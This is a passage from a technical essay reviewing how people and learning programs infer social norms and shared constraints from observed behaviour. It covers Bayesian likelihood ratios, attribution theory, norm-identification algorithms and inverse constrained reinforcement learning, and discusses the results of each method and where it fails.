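If half the diners would be tempted, this ratio is 1.99, and five abstentions in a row give a combined ratio above 20. If she wonders instead about whistling at the table, which only 5 percent of people would want to do, each diner who doesn't whistle gives a ratio of 1.047, and she needs 65 of them in a row to reach 20. For something that tempts 1 percent of people, she needs 595. If only 0.5 percent are tempted, the prohibition doesn't change how often people do it, so she can never detect it by watching for abstentions.

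A violation is much stronger evidence than an abstention. One whistler has a likelihood ratio of 0.005 / 0.05, or one tenth, which cancels the evidence from about 50 silent diners.

She needs even more abstentions if some people have no chance to do otherwise. Suppose that at any moment only one diner in ten could whistle, because the rest have their mouths full, and the stranger can't see which. She then needs 664 observations instead of 65. If she can see whose mouths are full, she can ignore those diners and needs only 65 observations of the others.

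The stranger can just as easily infer a prohibition that does not exist. If she wrongly believes that half of all diners want to whistle, five silent diners will give her a ratio above 20. In a cafeteria with no rule against whistling, five diners in a row will be silent 77 percent of the time. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, found such errors in a simulated learner and called them "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

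### Two groups in one room

So far every diner has belonged to one group. Suppose instead that half of them are staff, who have a norm of returning trays, and half are visitors, who do not. The stranger watches 50 of each. The staff return 45 trays and the visitors 15, so she sees 60 returns out of 100.

If she assumes that the norm covers everyone or no one, each returned tray multiplies her odds in favour of a norm by 3, and each abandoned tray divides them by 7. She ends up with odds of about 150,000 to one against a norm, even though half the people in the room have one. If she separates the diners by their staff badges, she finds overwhelming evidence for a norm among the staff and against one among the visitors.

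A learner needs to identify groups by some mark other than the behaviour it is trying to explain, such as a badge, a language or a shared table. Otherwise, it can redescribe any common preference as the norm of a subgroup. For example, a quarter of the diners in a cafeteria might return their trays 90 percent of the time and the rest 10 percent of the time. The figures would be the same whether there is no norm and that quarter likes returning trays, or nobody likes returning trays but that quarter has a norm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* includes some methods that cluster agents by behaviour and one that looks at how agents move and gather. Movement is the safer guide when the norm has nothing to do with movement.

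Even with independent marks, a learner that tries enough groupings will find a false norm. In a cafeteria with no norm of returning trays, the stranger should expect about one table in forty tables of three where all the diners returned their trays by chance. Smaller groups also provide less evidence. In Oldenburg and Tan's simulations, norms that applied only to one role were harder to pass on, partly because a newcomer could see few others in that role.

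### Conditions for reliable inference

A learner can rely on a behavioural distribution to reveal a norm when these conditions hold:

- The people differ in what they privately want, and the learner knows roughly how many would act this way without a norm.
- They decide independently, or the learner can tell who copied whom.
- They have a real opportunity to act otherwise, and some of them would like to.
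- Their incentives vary, so that no single payoff explains what all of them do.
- The learner knows who belongs to the group, from something other than the behaviour it is trying to explain.

It can be hard to meet all five at once. The stranger could find more varied tastes and incentives by watching more kinds of people, but she would also be more likely to include someone with different norms. If she watches only one close-knit group, she knows whose norms she is learning, but its members are more likely to share tastes and copy each other.

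The social psychologist Harold Kelley arrived at a similar scheme in the 1960s. He proposed that people explain behaviour as a statistician would, by looking for a cause that is present when the behaviour occurs and absent when it does not. *A Probabilistic Contrast Model of Causal Induction* (Cheng and Novick, 1990) describes the three kinds of information in his theory. Consensus is whether other people respond to something in the same way as the person whose behaviour is being explained. Distinctiveness is whether that person responds differently to other things. Consistency is whether the person responds to the same thing in the same way on other occasions.

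The stranger learns about consistency by watching one man at ten meals, and about consensus by watching ten different diners. To learn about distinctiveness, she would have to follow the diners to the restaurant next door. Kelley predicted that people will attribute the behaviour to the person when consistency is high and the other two are low, and to the stimulus, here the cafeteria, when all three are high. But a norm and a coin refund are both facts about the cafeteria, so Kelley's three kinds of information do not separate them, and telling them apart requires a change in the incentive. If everyone returned trays everywhere, nothing would vary with the behaviour, and a stricter version of Kelley's theory, by Jaspars and colleagues, predicts that people would then be unable to name a cause.

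McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, tested Kelley's predictions by giving 64 Yale students short reports such as "John laughs at the comedian", each with high or low consensus, distinctiveness and consistency information. Students attributed the laughter to John in 86 percent of answers when told that hardly anyone else laughed, that John laughed at almost every comedian, and that he had almost always laughed at this one. Among students given only the bare report, the figure was 24 percent. Kelley's main predictions held, but consensus, the most useful information for finding a norm, had the least influence. It accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in how often students attributed the behaviour to the person, compared with 22 percent for distinctiveness and 16 percent for consistency.

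Cheng and Novick doubt that people neglect consensus, which is the best evidence people have of norms. A report that almost everyone laughs at this comedian leaves out how everyone responds to other comedians, and students may have filled such gaps with their own assumptions. When Cheng and Novick supplied some of the missing information, they concluded that people's inferences were unbiased. Neither experiment included questions about norms, so at most they show how people use the kind of evidence needed to infer norms.

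### What behaviour cannot settle alone

All these calculations also assume that people usually do what they want or what a norm requires. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study inference without such an assumption. They model a person as a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and bias. The observer knows the behaviour perfectly and must infer p and R from it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

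For example, a man who returns his tray may want to return it and act on his wants. He may hate returning it and reliably do whatever he hates. Or he may want nothing and carry trays regardless. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the last two, strange as they seem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By that measure, the man who does whatever he hates is about as simple as the man who does what he likes, because their descriptions differ only by two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a full proof, that a realistic account of human wants and biases is more complicated than these strange ones.

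Watching ten people does not remove the difficulty, because the same explanations fit each of them. Varying their incentives does not remove it either. That method worked for Rolland and colleagues because they assumed that they knew how their experts turned rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that human errors are often systematic, so a shared bias can be another non-normative cause of shared behaviour. For example, if most people absent-mindedly finish whatever routine a room brings to mind, everyone in a cafeteria might carry their trays to the rack without a norm and without wanting to.

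Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs starting beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these beliefs normative assumptions, though the term does not refer to social norms. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

The assumptions need not be perfect. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out how far real behaviour can depart from the standard models before a learner draws wrong conclusions about the reward. Likewise, if people comply with a tray norm 80 percent of the time rather than 90, nine returns in ten still give the stranger a likelihood ratio of about 1,900. But she has to start with some belief about how wants and rules lead to actions, and she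 cannot learn that from the tray returns.

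## Simulated learners that watch a community comply

Anyone who writes a program to infer norms has to supply those starting beliefs. One early method gave the program every plan an agent could use to reach its goal. The program then treated a plan that agents repeatedly passed over as evidence of a prohibition, and an unnecessary step that they repeatedly took as evidence of an obligation.

Researchers have tested such programs on simulated agents that travel around a map, move blocks or pick apples. These agents are far simpler than people, but the researchers choose the agents' norms, so they can check which ones the programs found.

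### Plans used and plans passed over

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, describe a method they first presented in 2013. Many programs at the time learned norms by watching for sanctions, so they learned little in a community whose members mostly complied.

Oren and Meneguzzi's learner shares a plan library with the agents it watches, which contains ways to break large tasks into smaller ones. The learner sees an agent's series of actions and works out which task the agent was carrying out. It then lists every other plan that would have taken the agent from the same starting point to the same goal.

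One of their examples is a rule that travellers must not pass through London. Suppose, to add some details, that people can fly from Aberdeen to Paris by way of London, Amsterdam or Dublin. The learner's initial list of possible norms contains every conceivable obligation and no prohibitions. The first traveller changes planes at Amsterdam, so Amsterdam can't be forbidden, though it might be compulsory. London and Dublin can't be compulsory, but either might be forbidden, because the traveller could have gone through them and didn't. The next traveller goes through Dublin, which shows that Dublin is allowed and Amsterdam is optional. If a hundred more people use only those two airports, London is the only one that might still be forbidden.

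The basic method cannot handle violations. A single traveller who broke a ban on entering London would make the learner rule out the ban, and a single lapse would make it permanently discard a real obligation. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore add a version that keeps counts. If 95 of 100 travellers avoid London and 5 pass through it, the evidence for a prohibition outweighs the evidence against it by 19 to 1. The learner infers a prohibition if that ratio is above a threshold that the programmer sets.

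Obligations get an easier test because the published procedure adds to the count for an obligation whenever an agent passes through a place, but never adds to the count against it. Only a final check, which deletes anything that looks both compulsory and forbidden, limits the list of obligations.

The only test Oren and Meneguzzi mention comes from unpublished work on a simulated road network. Drivers kept to the correct side, avoided or passed through particular places, and obeyed rules such as a ban on left turns. When every driver complied, a newcomer identified the forbidden and compulsory places and actions. After only a few trips, it also listed many obligations that did not exist. They give no error rates, and the program they tested was simpler than the one they published.

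Oren and Meneguzzi also point out that agents may all do something because the library offers no other way, or because the other ways are worse. If the only corridor out of the cafeteria runs past the tray rack, everybody will walk past the rack, and this learner may conclude that a norm requires it. Real prohibitions can also lead the learner to infer false ones. If norms forbid using the only two roads into a village, nobody will visit the village, and the learner will conclude that visiting it is forbidden. Oren and Meneguzzi consider this mistake harmless, since an agent that obeys the road norms could not get there anyway.

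A more serious problem for telling norms from preferences is that the method ignores who made each trip. Oren and Meneguzzi allow the records to come from many agents or from one agent pursuing many goals. One man who hates London's airports and flies to Paris every week would leave the same record as a hundred travellers obeying a rule.

### Comparing each norm with no norm

A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how many travellers would go through London if there were no rule. If only 5 percent would, the learner should expect a count of 95 to 5 even when no rule exists.

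Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*, replaced the counts with odds. (Oren was one of the colleagues.) For each candidate norm, their learner computes a likelihood ratio against there being no norms at all. It assumes that an agent complies with probability c, which gives:

P(journey | norm) = c × (share of the permitted plans that fit the journey) + (1 − c) × (share of all plans that fit it)

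Suppose there are four equally good routes from Aberdeen to Paris, one of them through London, and the learner expects 99 percent of travellers to comply with norms (c = 0.99). Without a norm, each route has a probability of 0.25. If London is forbidden, compliant travellers choose among the other three routes, while the rest still choose among all four. The London route then has a probability of 0.0025, and each of the others 0.3325. The likelihood ratio in favour of the norm is therefore 1.33 for a journey that avoids London and 0.01 for one that goes through it, so one violation cancels the evidence from about 16 compliant journeys. If the learner expects 30 percent of travellers to ignore norms, one violation cancels the evidence from only about six.

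The comparison depends on knowing how agents choose when no norm applies. The learner could weight plans differently, but Cranefield and colleagues weighted them all equally in their tests. If an airline cut its fares to Amsterdam, this learner too would mistake the extra trips there for evidence of a norm.

Cranefield and colleagues tested their learner on a network of 35 points. Agents travelled between the points and obeyed norms such as never visiting a certain place, or always going straight from one particular place to another. A later paper reports that seven of the 1,932 candidate norms were real. Cranefield and colleagues measured precision as the share of the learner's journeys that obeyed the real norms, and recall as the share of permitted journeys that the learner would make.

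When agents broke norms 1 percent of the time, the learner reached 65 percent precision and 96 percent recall after 20 observed journeys. When they broke norms 30 percent of the time, it reached 67 percent precision and 85 percent recall. Oren and Meneguzzi's counting method scored zero on both measures from the fifth journey on. By then it had inferred about 28 norms, which together ruled out every journey that the real norms allowed.

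This comparison disadvantaged the counting method because Cranefield and colleagues set its threshold at 0.5, so a place could count as forbidden even when the evidence against a prohibition was nearly twice as strong as the evidence for it. They also admit that they wrote the norms in their own learner's rule language, which may have favoured it over the other methods. In this comparison, the learner also saw agents being punished for violations, so it did not rely on compliance alone.

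Even so, about a third of the journeys it planned broke a real norm. It always adopted the highest-ranked candidates, usually 18, even when the odds did not favour them over there being no norm. Since only seven norms were real, at least 11 of the 18 were false or restated a real norm in other words.

The network may have limited what the learner could infer, because it was a tree, in which only one direct route joins any two points. If agents never doubled back, a compliant agent had no alternative route to reject. Under the formula above, its journey could then lower the odds of a norm that forbade that journey, but could not raise the odds of any norm.

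### Rules that nobody can list in advance

A list of 1,932 candidate rules is only possible if the rules are short. People's rules have conditions and exceptions, and a language that allows conditions inside conditions can produce infinitely many rules. So in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, Cranefield and Dhiman (2021) gave their learner a grammar for writing rules rather than a list of them.

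The grammar also sets the learner's starting beliefs. It assigns a probability of one half to there being no norm, and gives short, general rules a higher probability than long, specific ones. The learner then searches by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard way of exploring a set of possibilities too large to check one by one. It begins with a random rule and uses the grammar to replace some part of it. The learner moves to the new rule if it is better, based on both its starting probability and how well it predicts the observed behaviour. It sometimes moves to a worse rule so that it does not get stuck. In the long run, the search should spend time on each rule in proportion to its probability.

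The test used a simulated robot arm that had to clear five coloured blocks from part of a table and put each one in one of three zones. The real norm required the robot to put the next block in zone 2 after putting a red block in zone 1, but always allowed it to put a square block in zone 3.

Without a norm, the robot chose a zone at random. If the learner is sure that the robot complies, each round block placed in zone 2, as the norm requires, gives a likelihood ratio of 3, because the robot would have put it there by chance a third of the time. A square block placed there gives a ratio of only 1.5, because the norm allows square blocks in two zones.

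Cranefield and Dhiman varied the share of tasks in which the robot ignored the norm from 0 to 55 percent, and told the learner that share. Up to 25 percent, the learner could find the real norm or an equivalent one by choosing the most probable rule in its search. Above that, "no norm" sometimes scored higher. When the learner instead followed the rule that came up most often in its search, its behaviour was still close to what the norm required, with precision between 77 and 98 percent and recall between 88 and 98 percent.

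The experiments tested only one norm, with three trials at each level. Each trial ran ten searches to check whether they would settle on the same distribution over rules, but the searches drifted further apart as they went on. The method could find a good rule, but its estimates of how probable the alternatives were proved unreliable. On the older travel test, it did about as well as the 2016 method when violations were rare, and slightly worse when agents broke norms 30 percent of the time.

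The robot had no preferences about where the blocks went, so any regularity had to come from the norm. The learner would have mistaken a private habit, such as putting something in zone 2 after a red block, for a norm.

### Agents with something to lose

Oldenburg and Tan give their agents a reason to break the norms. Their learner assumes that every agent pursues its own interests within a shared set of rules, so when agents pass up a reward, the learner looks for a rule that would explain why.

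They build on the Markov game, a standard model in which several agents act at once, their actions change the state of the world, and each agent collects its own rewards. Oldenburg and Tan add norms to make a norm-augmented Markov game. A norm v looks at an agent's history h and returns 1 if the agent has broken the rule and 0 if it has not. Each agent has a belief P(v) about whether the norm exists, and a cost C(v) that it suffers for breaking it. It then tries to maximise:

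own reward − the sum over all norms of P(v) × C(v) × v(h)

An agent gives less weight to a norm it is unsure about, and an agent with no penalty for violations ignores norms altogether. The learner in the experiments has a high penalty, so it has an incentive to comply with whatever norms it infers.

Formally, believing that a norm exists means believing that agents as a whole will comply with it at least a certain proportion of the time. The definition does not mention approval or disapproval. In Cialdini's terms, the learner infers a descriptive norm in the form of a rule, then treats it as an injunctive one.

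The simulated world contains apple orchards, a river and a territory for each agent. Apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirty. Each agent gets a reward of 1 for every apple it eats and loses 0.01 for every action. An agent's appearance shows whether it is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", and some norms apply to only one of these roles.

A prohibition consists of an action and a result that the action must not have, such as moving onto a square that has an apple on it and belongs to somebody else. An obligation consists of a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30 percent dirty, a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Agents look for apples while obeying the prohibitions until something triggers an obligation, then work on that until they have met it.

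### How the learner changes its mind

The learner uses Bayes' rule to update its belief that a norm exists. To do this, it needs to know how probable the others' actions would be if the norm existed. It calculates how valuable each available action would then be to the agent it is watching, and assumes that the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to that action's value.

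Suppose an agent can either take an apple from a neighbour's land, which is worth 1, or wait, which is worth 0, ignoring any penalty for acting and what happens later. Without a norm, it takes the apple 73 percent of the time. If a norm forbids this and violating it subtracts 1, both options are worth 0, and the agent takes the apple half the time. Each decision to wait therefore favours the norm by a likelihood ratio of 0.50/0.27, or about 1.9. The learner starts by giving each candidate norm a 5 percent probability and adopts those that reach 95 percent, so ten decisions to wait would be enough for it to adopt this one.

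This calculation requires the learner to know how much the others want apples. In the experiments, an apple is worth the same to everybody, so the learner never has to work out whether others avoid apples because of a rule or because they dislike them.

Oldenburg and Tan make two simplifications. First, the learner assumes everyone else already knows the norms for certain and acts on them, so it can infer the norms without working out what each agent believes about them. They acknowledge that this assumption may be false, since the others may also be unsure.

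As a further simplification, the learner updates its belief in each of the 68 candidate norms separately, as if that candidate were the only norm in the world. Comparing every possible set of norms would mean considering 2⁶⁸ sets, or about 300 billion billion. Separate updates reduce the work to 68 small calculations, but the learner can no longer account for one norm already explaining the evidence for another.

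### Which norms it found

In the main test, one learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps, and Oldenburg and Tan ran each condition 13 times. The experienced agents followed up to five norms (two prohibitions and three obligations). Recall is the share of the real norms that the learner adopted, and precision is the share of its adopted norms that were real.

| Norms in force | Precision after 75 steps | Recall after 75 steps | Precision after 300 steps | Recall after 300 steps |
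|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

The learner found most of the norms quickly. Oldenburg and Tan contrast its 300 steps with the millions that learners without a model of the world have needed. But their learner started with a good model of the world and of the other agents, and with a list of candidate norms that included all the correct ones.

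Precision was low throughout and fell as the learner watched for longer. With five norms in force, a recall of 0.83 means the learner found about four of them, and a precision of 0.32 means it adopted about 13 rules. With one norm in force, it adopted nine or ten rules and found the real one in a little over half the runs. These counts are rough because they combine averages. In both cases, it adopted about nine rules that no experienced agent followed as a norm. Precision therefore seems to be much lower with one norm because there were fewer real norms to find, not because the learner was more prone to inventing them.

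Some of these false rules concerned situations that the agents avoided for other reasons. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, and the learner concluded that nobody was allowed to move when the river was more than 55 percent dirty. This rule would count as a norm under the formal definition, since nobody ever broke it. But none of the agents believed in it, and they had no chance to break it while the river stayed clean. If the cleaners left, the river would fill with dirt, and the learner would stand still when somebody needed to clean it.

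Other false rules overlapped with real ones. The candidates included seven rules for cleaners, which differed only in how much dirt triggered the duty to clean, from 30 to 60 percent in steps of 5. A cleaner who starts at 30 percent also does what the other six rules require. The learner judged each rule separately and often accepted several. If it had considered them together, it would have seen that the 30 percent rule was enough to explain the behaviour.

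Someone who believed all seven rules would behave exactly like someone who believed only the first, so some of the learner's errors would not affect its behaviour. Its precision of 0.32 therefore can't be compared directly with the 65 percent that Cranefield and colleagues reported. They counted journeys that broke a norm, whereas Oldenburg and Tan counted rules that were not on the true list, including harmless ones.

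The learner also missed a real obligation. Farmers were obliged to pay cleaners in apples, but paying meant chasing a moving cleaner, and they often failed. The learner took the missed payments as evidence that the obligation didn't exist, and after 300 steps its average belief in it was only 0.4. People seldom make this mistake about debts, because they can see that somebody is trying to pay. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a better learner would distinguish agents who fail to meet an obligation from agents who have none.

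A belief of 0.4 could mean that the evidence conflicts or that there is hardly any. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, distinguish these cases by giving each norm a range instead of a single number. A wide range means the learner has seen little evidence, and a narrow one near the middle means it has seen a lot of disagreement. They tested this on people's answers about what is permitted in places such as a library or a boardroom, so they haven't shown that it works on observed behaviour. Their framework also allows a learner to count a person who is quiet in a library as endorsing a norm of quiet, although that person may just have nothing to say.

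Oldenburg and Tan also compared the community with all five norms in force and with none. With the norms, the agents collected more reward and most orchards stayed productive, whereas the orchards quickly dried up without them. This shows that the norms were useful, but it is weaker evidence about the learner, because three of the four agents knew the norms from the start.

### Passing norms on and making them up

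In another experiment, agents died and newcomers who knew no norms replaced them. Six agents lived together, two in each role, and three of them started out knowing the norms. A prohibition on overpicking survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps, twice as long as a learner had needed to learn most of them in the first test.

Newcomers had few others in their role to learn from, and the way agents handled doubt made this worse. Every ten steps, each agent chose again which norms to follow, with a probability that depended on how strongly it believed in them. An agent on its way to clean the river might drop the obligation and go back to picking apples, and anyone watching would see an agent that did not clean. The losses may therefore reflect this way of choosing more than obligations in general.

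Oldenburg and Tan also put three learners together with no norms. Each assumed that the others knew the rules. When one happened to try a rule, the others took its behaviour as evidence that the rule existed and became more likely to follow it. Over time, the three came to believe in the same norms, although nobody had punished or instructed them.

Many of these norms were useless. In what appear to be 8 of the 13 runs, the agents came to believe that they must not move when the river was more than 60 percent dirty, and in about 6, that they must not move while facing east. (The published table gives these frequencies as 0.61 and 0.46 percent, which only make sense as fractions of the 13 runs.) Oldenburg and Tan attribute this to the built-in penalty for violations, which made agents obey any rule they believed in, useful or not. They expect agents to end up with better norms if they are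 more selective about which ones they follow.

A learner that joined this group late would be right to infer a rule against moving while facing east, because by then the others would believe in the rule and follow it. But the rule would exist only because each of them had wrongly assumed that the others knew something.

### Later methods

Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues (2026), in *Norm mining, identification, and detection*, reviewed 35 studies of how agents can identify norms. They found that the methods still had trouble with large problems, changing conditions and real-world use, and recommended combining them with large language models.

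*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) keeps the main idea of Oldenburg and Tan's method. Its agents look for behaviour that does not seem to benefit whoever is doing it, and combine these observations from many agents to infer shared norms. But it makes the beliefs in all the candidate norms add up to one. This should stop a learner from fully accepting seven versions of the same cleaning rule, but it also means that a learner cannot fully believe in two separate norms when both exist. The agents also adjust their beliefs according to how effective a norm appears to be. That may help a hospital choose good rules, but it is a poor way to tell which norms exist, since a rule can be effective without being a norm and many norms achieve little.

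Language models could also remove the need for a programmer to write the list of candidates or the grammar. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to generate short programs that might explain an agent's observed behaviour. Bayesian inference then gives more weight to the programs that best predict the agent's actions. The method models one agent at a time, so it would treat a norm and a personal habit alike. To find norms, it would have to search for a piece of code that explained the behaviour of many agents at once.

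In *Reading the Room* (2026), a language model joins a conversation with a hidden norm and estimates what each other participant believes the norm to be, a step that Oldenburg and Tan skipped. It also judges whether they are teaching or enforcing the norm. The separate estimates could help it notice when the others disagree. But it is told in its instructions that the others know the norm, so it starts from the same assumption that led Oldenburg and Tan's three learners to agree on rules that none of them had known.

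## Estimating private goals and shared rules together

Oldenburg and Tan's learner was given how much everyone wanted apples, and Cranefield and Dhiman's robot had no preference about where its blocks went. But a learner watching people has to infer both what each person wants and which rules they share. Several methods estimate the two together. Most come from robotics, where the shared rules are usually about safety.

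### Forbidden, or just not on the way

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers what a demonstrator is forbidden to do, given the demonstrator's goal. The learner works out how it would pursue the same goal if nothing were forbidden, then compares that with what the demonstrator did. If the demonstrator passed up a better option, a constraint may have ruled it out.

This comparison is not much use when the learner sees only one goal. Suppose a courtyard has nine squares, numbered like a telephone keypad, with grass on square 5 and a rule against walking on it. People step from one square to the next, never diagonally, and take the shortest route the rule allows. A woman walks from 1 to 3 by way of 2. She would have taken the same route whether or not any of the other six squares was forbidden, so watching her, or a hundred more people making the same trip, doesn't show the learner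 which of those six are forbidden.

The routes of people with other errands narrow down the possibilities. One person walks from square 1 to 7, so squares 4 and 7 must be allowed. Another walks from 7 to 9, so 8 and 9 must be allowed too. Then a man on square 2 wants to get to 8. The shortest route is two steps, straight across the grass on square 5, but he takes four steps, through 3, 6 and 9. His detour shows that square 6 is allowed and gives the learner its first positive reason to think that square 5 is forbidden.

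One person on four errands who hates getting her shoes wet could have taken the same routes. The learner can tell a constraint from a goal by observing behaviour under different goals, but it has to watch different people to tell a shared rule from a personal one.

### Known goals and one unknown constraint

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) set out the problem of finding a constraint that holds across many tasks. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) developed a more general method. The paper opens with the example of a friend in your kitchen, who will try not to break your plates whether you asked for toast or for clean dishes.

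The learner starts with a reward function for each task, demonstrations of each task, and a set of candidate constraints. It then repeats two steps:

1. For each task, train an agent to earn as much reward as possible without breaking the current constraint.
2. Choose the constraint that all the agents trained so far break most, compared with the demonstrators.

At first, an agent going from 2 to 8 in the courtyard would walk over the grass. The demonstrator didn't, so the next constraint would forbid walking on the grass.

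A constraint learned from a single task tends to be too strict. Designers commonly reward agents for behaving a little randomly, so an agent has some chance of visiting every square it can reach. The easiest way to tell the agent apart from the demonstrator is then to forbid every square the demonstrator did not visit.

Even so, Kim and colleagues prove that one task is enough to match the demonstrator on that task. After enough repetitions, the method finds a constraint under which a new agent earns at least as much as the demonstrator and breaks the true constraint hardly any more than the demonstrator does, even if the learner hasn't found the true constraint. Their proof that the learner can identify the true constraint exactly requires as many distinct, optimal demonstrators as there are combinations of a situation and an action. For nine squares and four directions, that would be 36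 demonstrators, none of whom could behave like a mixture of the others.

They consider this too strong a requirement and prove a weaker result about new tasks. If all tasks are drawn at random from the same source and the learner has seen enough of them, its agents will on average be nearly as safe and successful as the demonstrators.

The main test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with ten tasks that began and ended in different places. The robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for every step inside one. The learner inferred nonexistent walls from a single task, and these would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a constraint from each task separately and then combining the ten results also failed. When the learner fitted one constraint to all ten tasks, it recovered most of the real maze, although it had never been inside it.

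### Unknown goals

A newcomer usually doesn't know what each person is trying to do. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by not estimating anyone's goal. It assumes only that all the demonstrators stayed within the same limits.

The learner reduces each demonstrator's behaviour to a few averages. Suppose one safe driver spends 10 percent of her time too close to the car in front and never speeds, while another speeds 20 percent of the time and never gets too close. The method allows for rules that limit a weighted sum of such averages. Any rule of this form that both drivers satisfy also permits every blend of the two, such as 5 percent tailgating and 10 percent speeding. The learner therefore treats all blends of the demonstrators' averages as a safe region. Given a new goal, it looks for the best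 behaviour inside that region.

A driver who tailgates 10 percent of the time and speeds 20 percent of the time is outside the region, which seems right. A driver who never does either is also outside it, because nobody in the sample drove like that and the learner has no information that less tailgating is better.

Every behaviour in the region is safe if all the demonstrators behaved safely, even if they were bad at getting what they wanted. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger region would have this guarantee. If the demonstrators are close to optimal and new goals come from a distribution similar to theirs, the best behaviour in the region eventually becomes as good as the best behaviour the rules allow.

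Kim and colleagues object that a learner limited to repeating what others have done cannot generalise, and might do very badly on a new task. Driving experiments by Lindner and colleagues partly answer this. Their system learned from demonstrations of cars turning left and right at a simulated junction, and then had to go straight on. It drove safely, and did well once it had enough demonstrations. When its search found no plan inside the safe region, it stopped before the junction and stayed there.

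Lindner and colleagues also show why a learner cannot always represent a shared rule as a penalty added to everyone's reward. Suppose a rule lets drivers speed for at most a tenth of each journey. With a fixed penalty per minute of speeding, a driver in a hurry may speed all the way while a patient one never speeds, and no single penalty will hold both to a tenth. In their tests on ten-by-ten grids, none of the methods that used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning produced safe behaviour. In the driving tests, those methods mostly avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances that conflicted with the driver's goal.

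### Work since 2025

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that, in an idealised version of the problem, these methods recover every situation from which breaking the rule has become inevitable, rather than the rule itself.

Suppose an office requires everyone to arrive by nine, and the journey takes twenty minutes. Everyone who complies will have left home by 8:50. A learner watching these employees cannot tell whether the rule is to arrive by nine or not to be at home at 8:50, because their behaviour fits both. The distinction makes no difference while everyone's journey takes twenty minutes. But under the second rule, a new employee who lives next door would leave home earlier than she needed to, and one who lives an hour away could obey the rule and still be late. Qadri and colleagues therefore warn against applying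 a learned constraint to a system that works differently, such as a car with weaker brakes.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) extends the multi-task method to controllers that keep a machine out of unsafe states, but still requires a known reward.

Syed Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, estimate unknown goals and a shared constraint at the same time. Their learner gets a collection of journeys with no record of who made each one. It estimates how likely each journey is to have come from each type of traveller, and what each type prefers. It then forbids the unvisited square whose removal would make the journeys most probable. It repeats these steps until forbidding another square would improve the fit too little to matter.

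They tested this on a six-by-six map, with ten journeys by a traveller who liked grass and ten by one who liked rocks. Neither could enter the water. The learner correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked several ordinary squares that neither traveller had visited. Forbidding an unvisited square never makes the observed journeys less probable, because it removes only routes that nobody took. The likelihood therefore always favours a longer list of forbidden squares, and only the stopping threshold keeps the list short.

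### Values that vary around a group average

All these methods assume that one constraint applies equally to everyone, though members of a group often have similar but not identical values. Hierarchical Bayesian learning represents this by treating each person's values as a draw from a group distribution, and estimates those values and the distribution together.

For example, suppose that members of a group give strangers' welfare an average weight of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The learner should guess 0.3 for a member it has never observed. If one of her choices then suggests a weight of 0.6, with a standard error of 0.1, the estimate should move halfway, to 0.45. Four such choices would move it to 0.54. If the learner is also unsure of the group's average, her choices will change its estimates for other members too.

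Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, use this idea to explain how children could learn whose welfare matters, and how much. Each person in their model gives weights to six categories: themselves, their kin, their group, people in general, people with whom they exchange favours, and members of a wider cooperative circle. The weights vary around the average for the person's group:

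individual's weights ~ Normal(group's average weights, spread within the group)

They simulated a society of 20 people in two groups. A learner observed 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions in which somebody traded off one person's welfare against another's. Like a child, it mostly saw decisions by its own kin and group. It soon had good estimates of its own group's values but remained unsure about the other group's. It also quickly worked out who belonged to the cooperative circle. It was slower and less accurate at finding pairs who exchanged favours, because there were few of them.

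Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the group's average weights its moral norms. But if everyone in a group is very fond of their cousins, the average weight on kin will be high even if nobody would object to someone who wasn't. The people in the model also don't plan for the consequences of their actions, so fear of gossip never leads them to help a cousin. A narrow spread of weights within the group might suggest a norm, since social pressure can make people more alike, but a shared upbringing can too. The simulations did not vary this spread.

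### The same people in different company

In the model that Villin and Dimitrakakis use to tell self-interest from concern for others, a person i in a group of n people acts to maximise:

own reward + λᵢ × (average reward of the other n − 1 people)

Here λᵢ is the person's altruism. It is 0 for someone selfish, 1 for someone who gives others' average reward the same weight as their own, and negative for someone spiteful.

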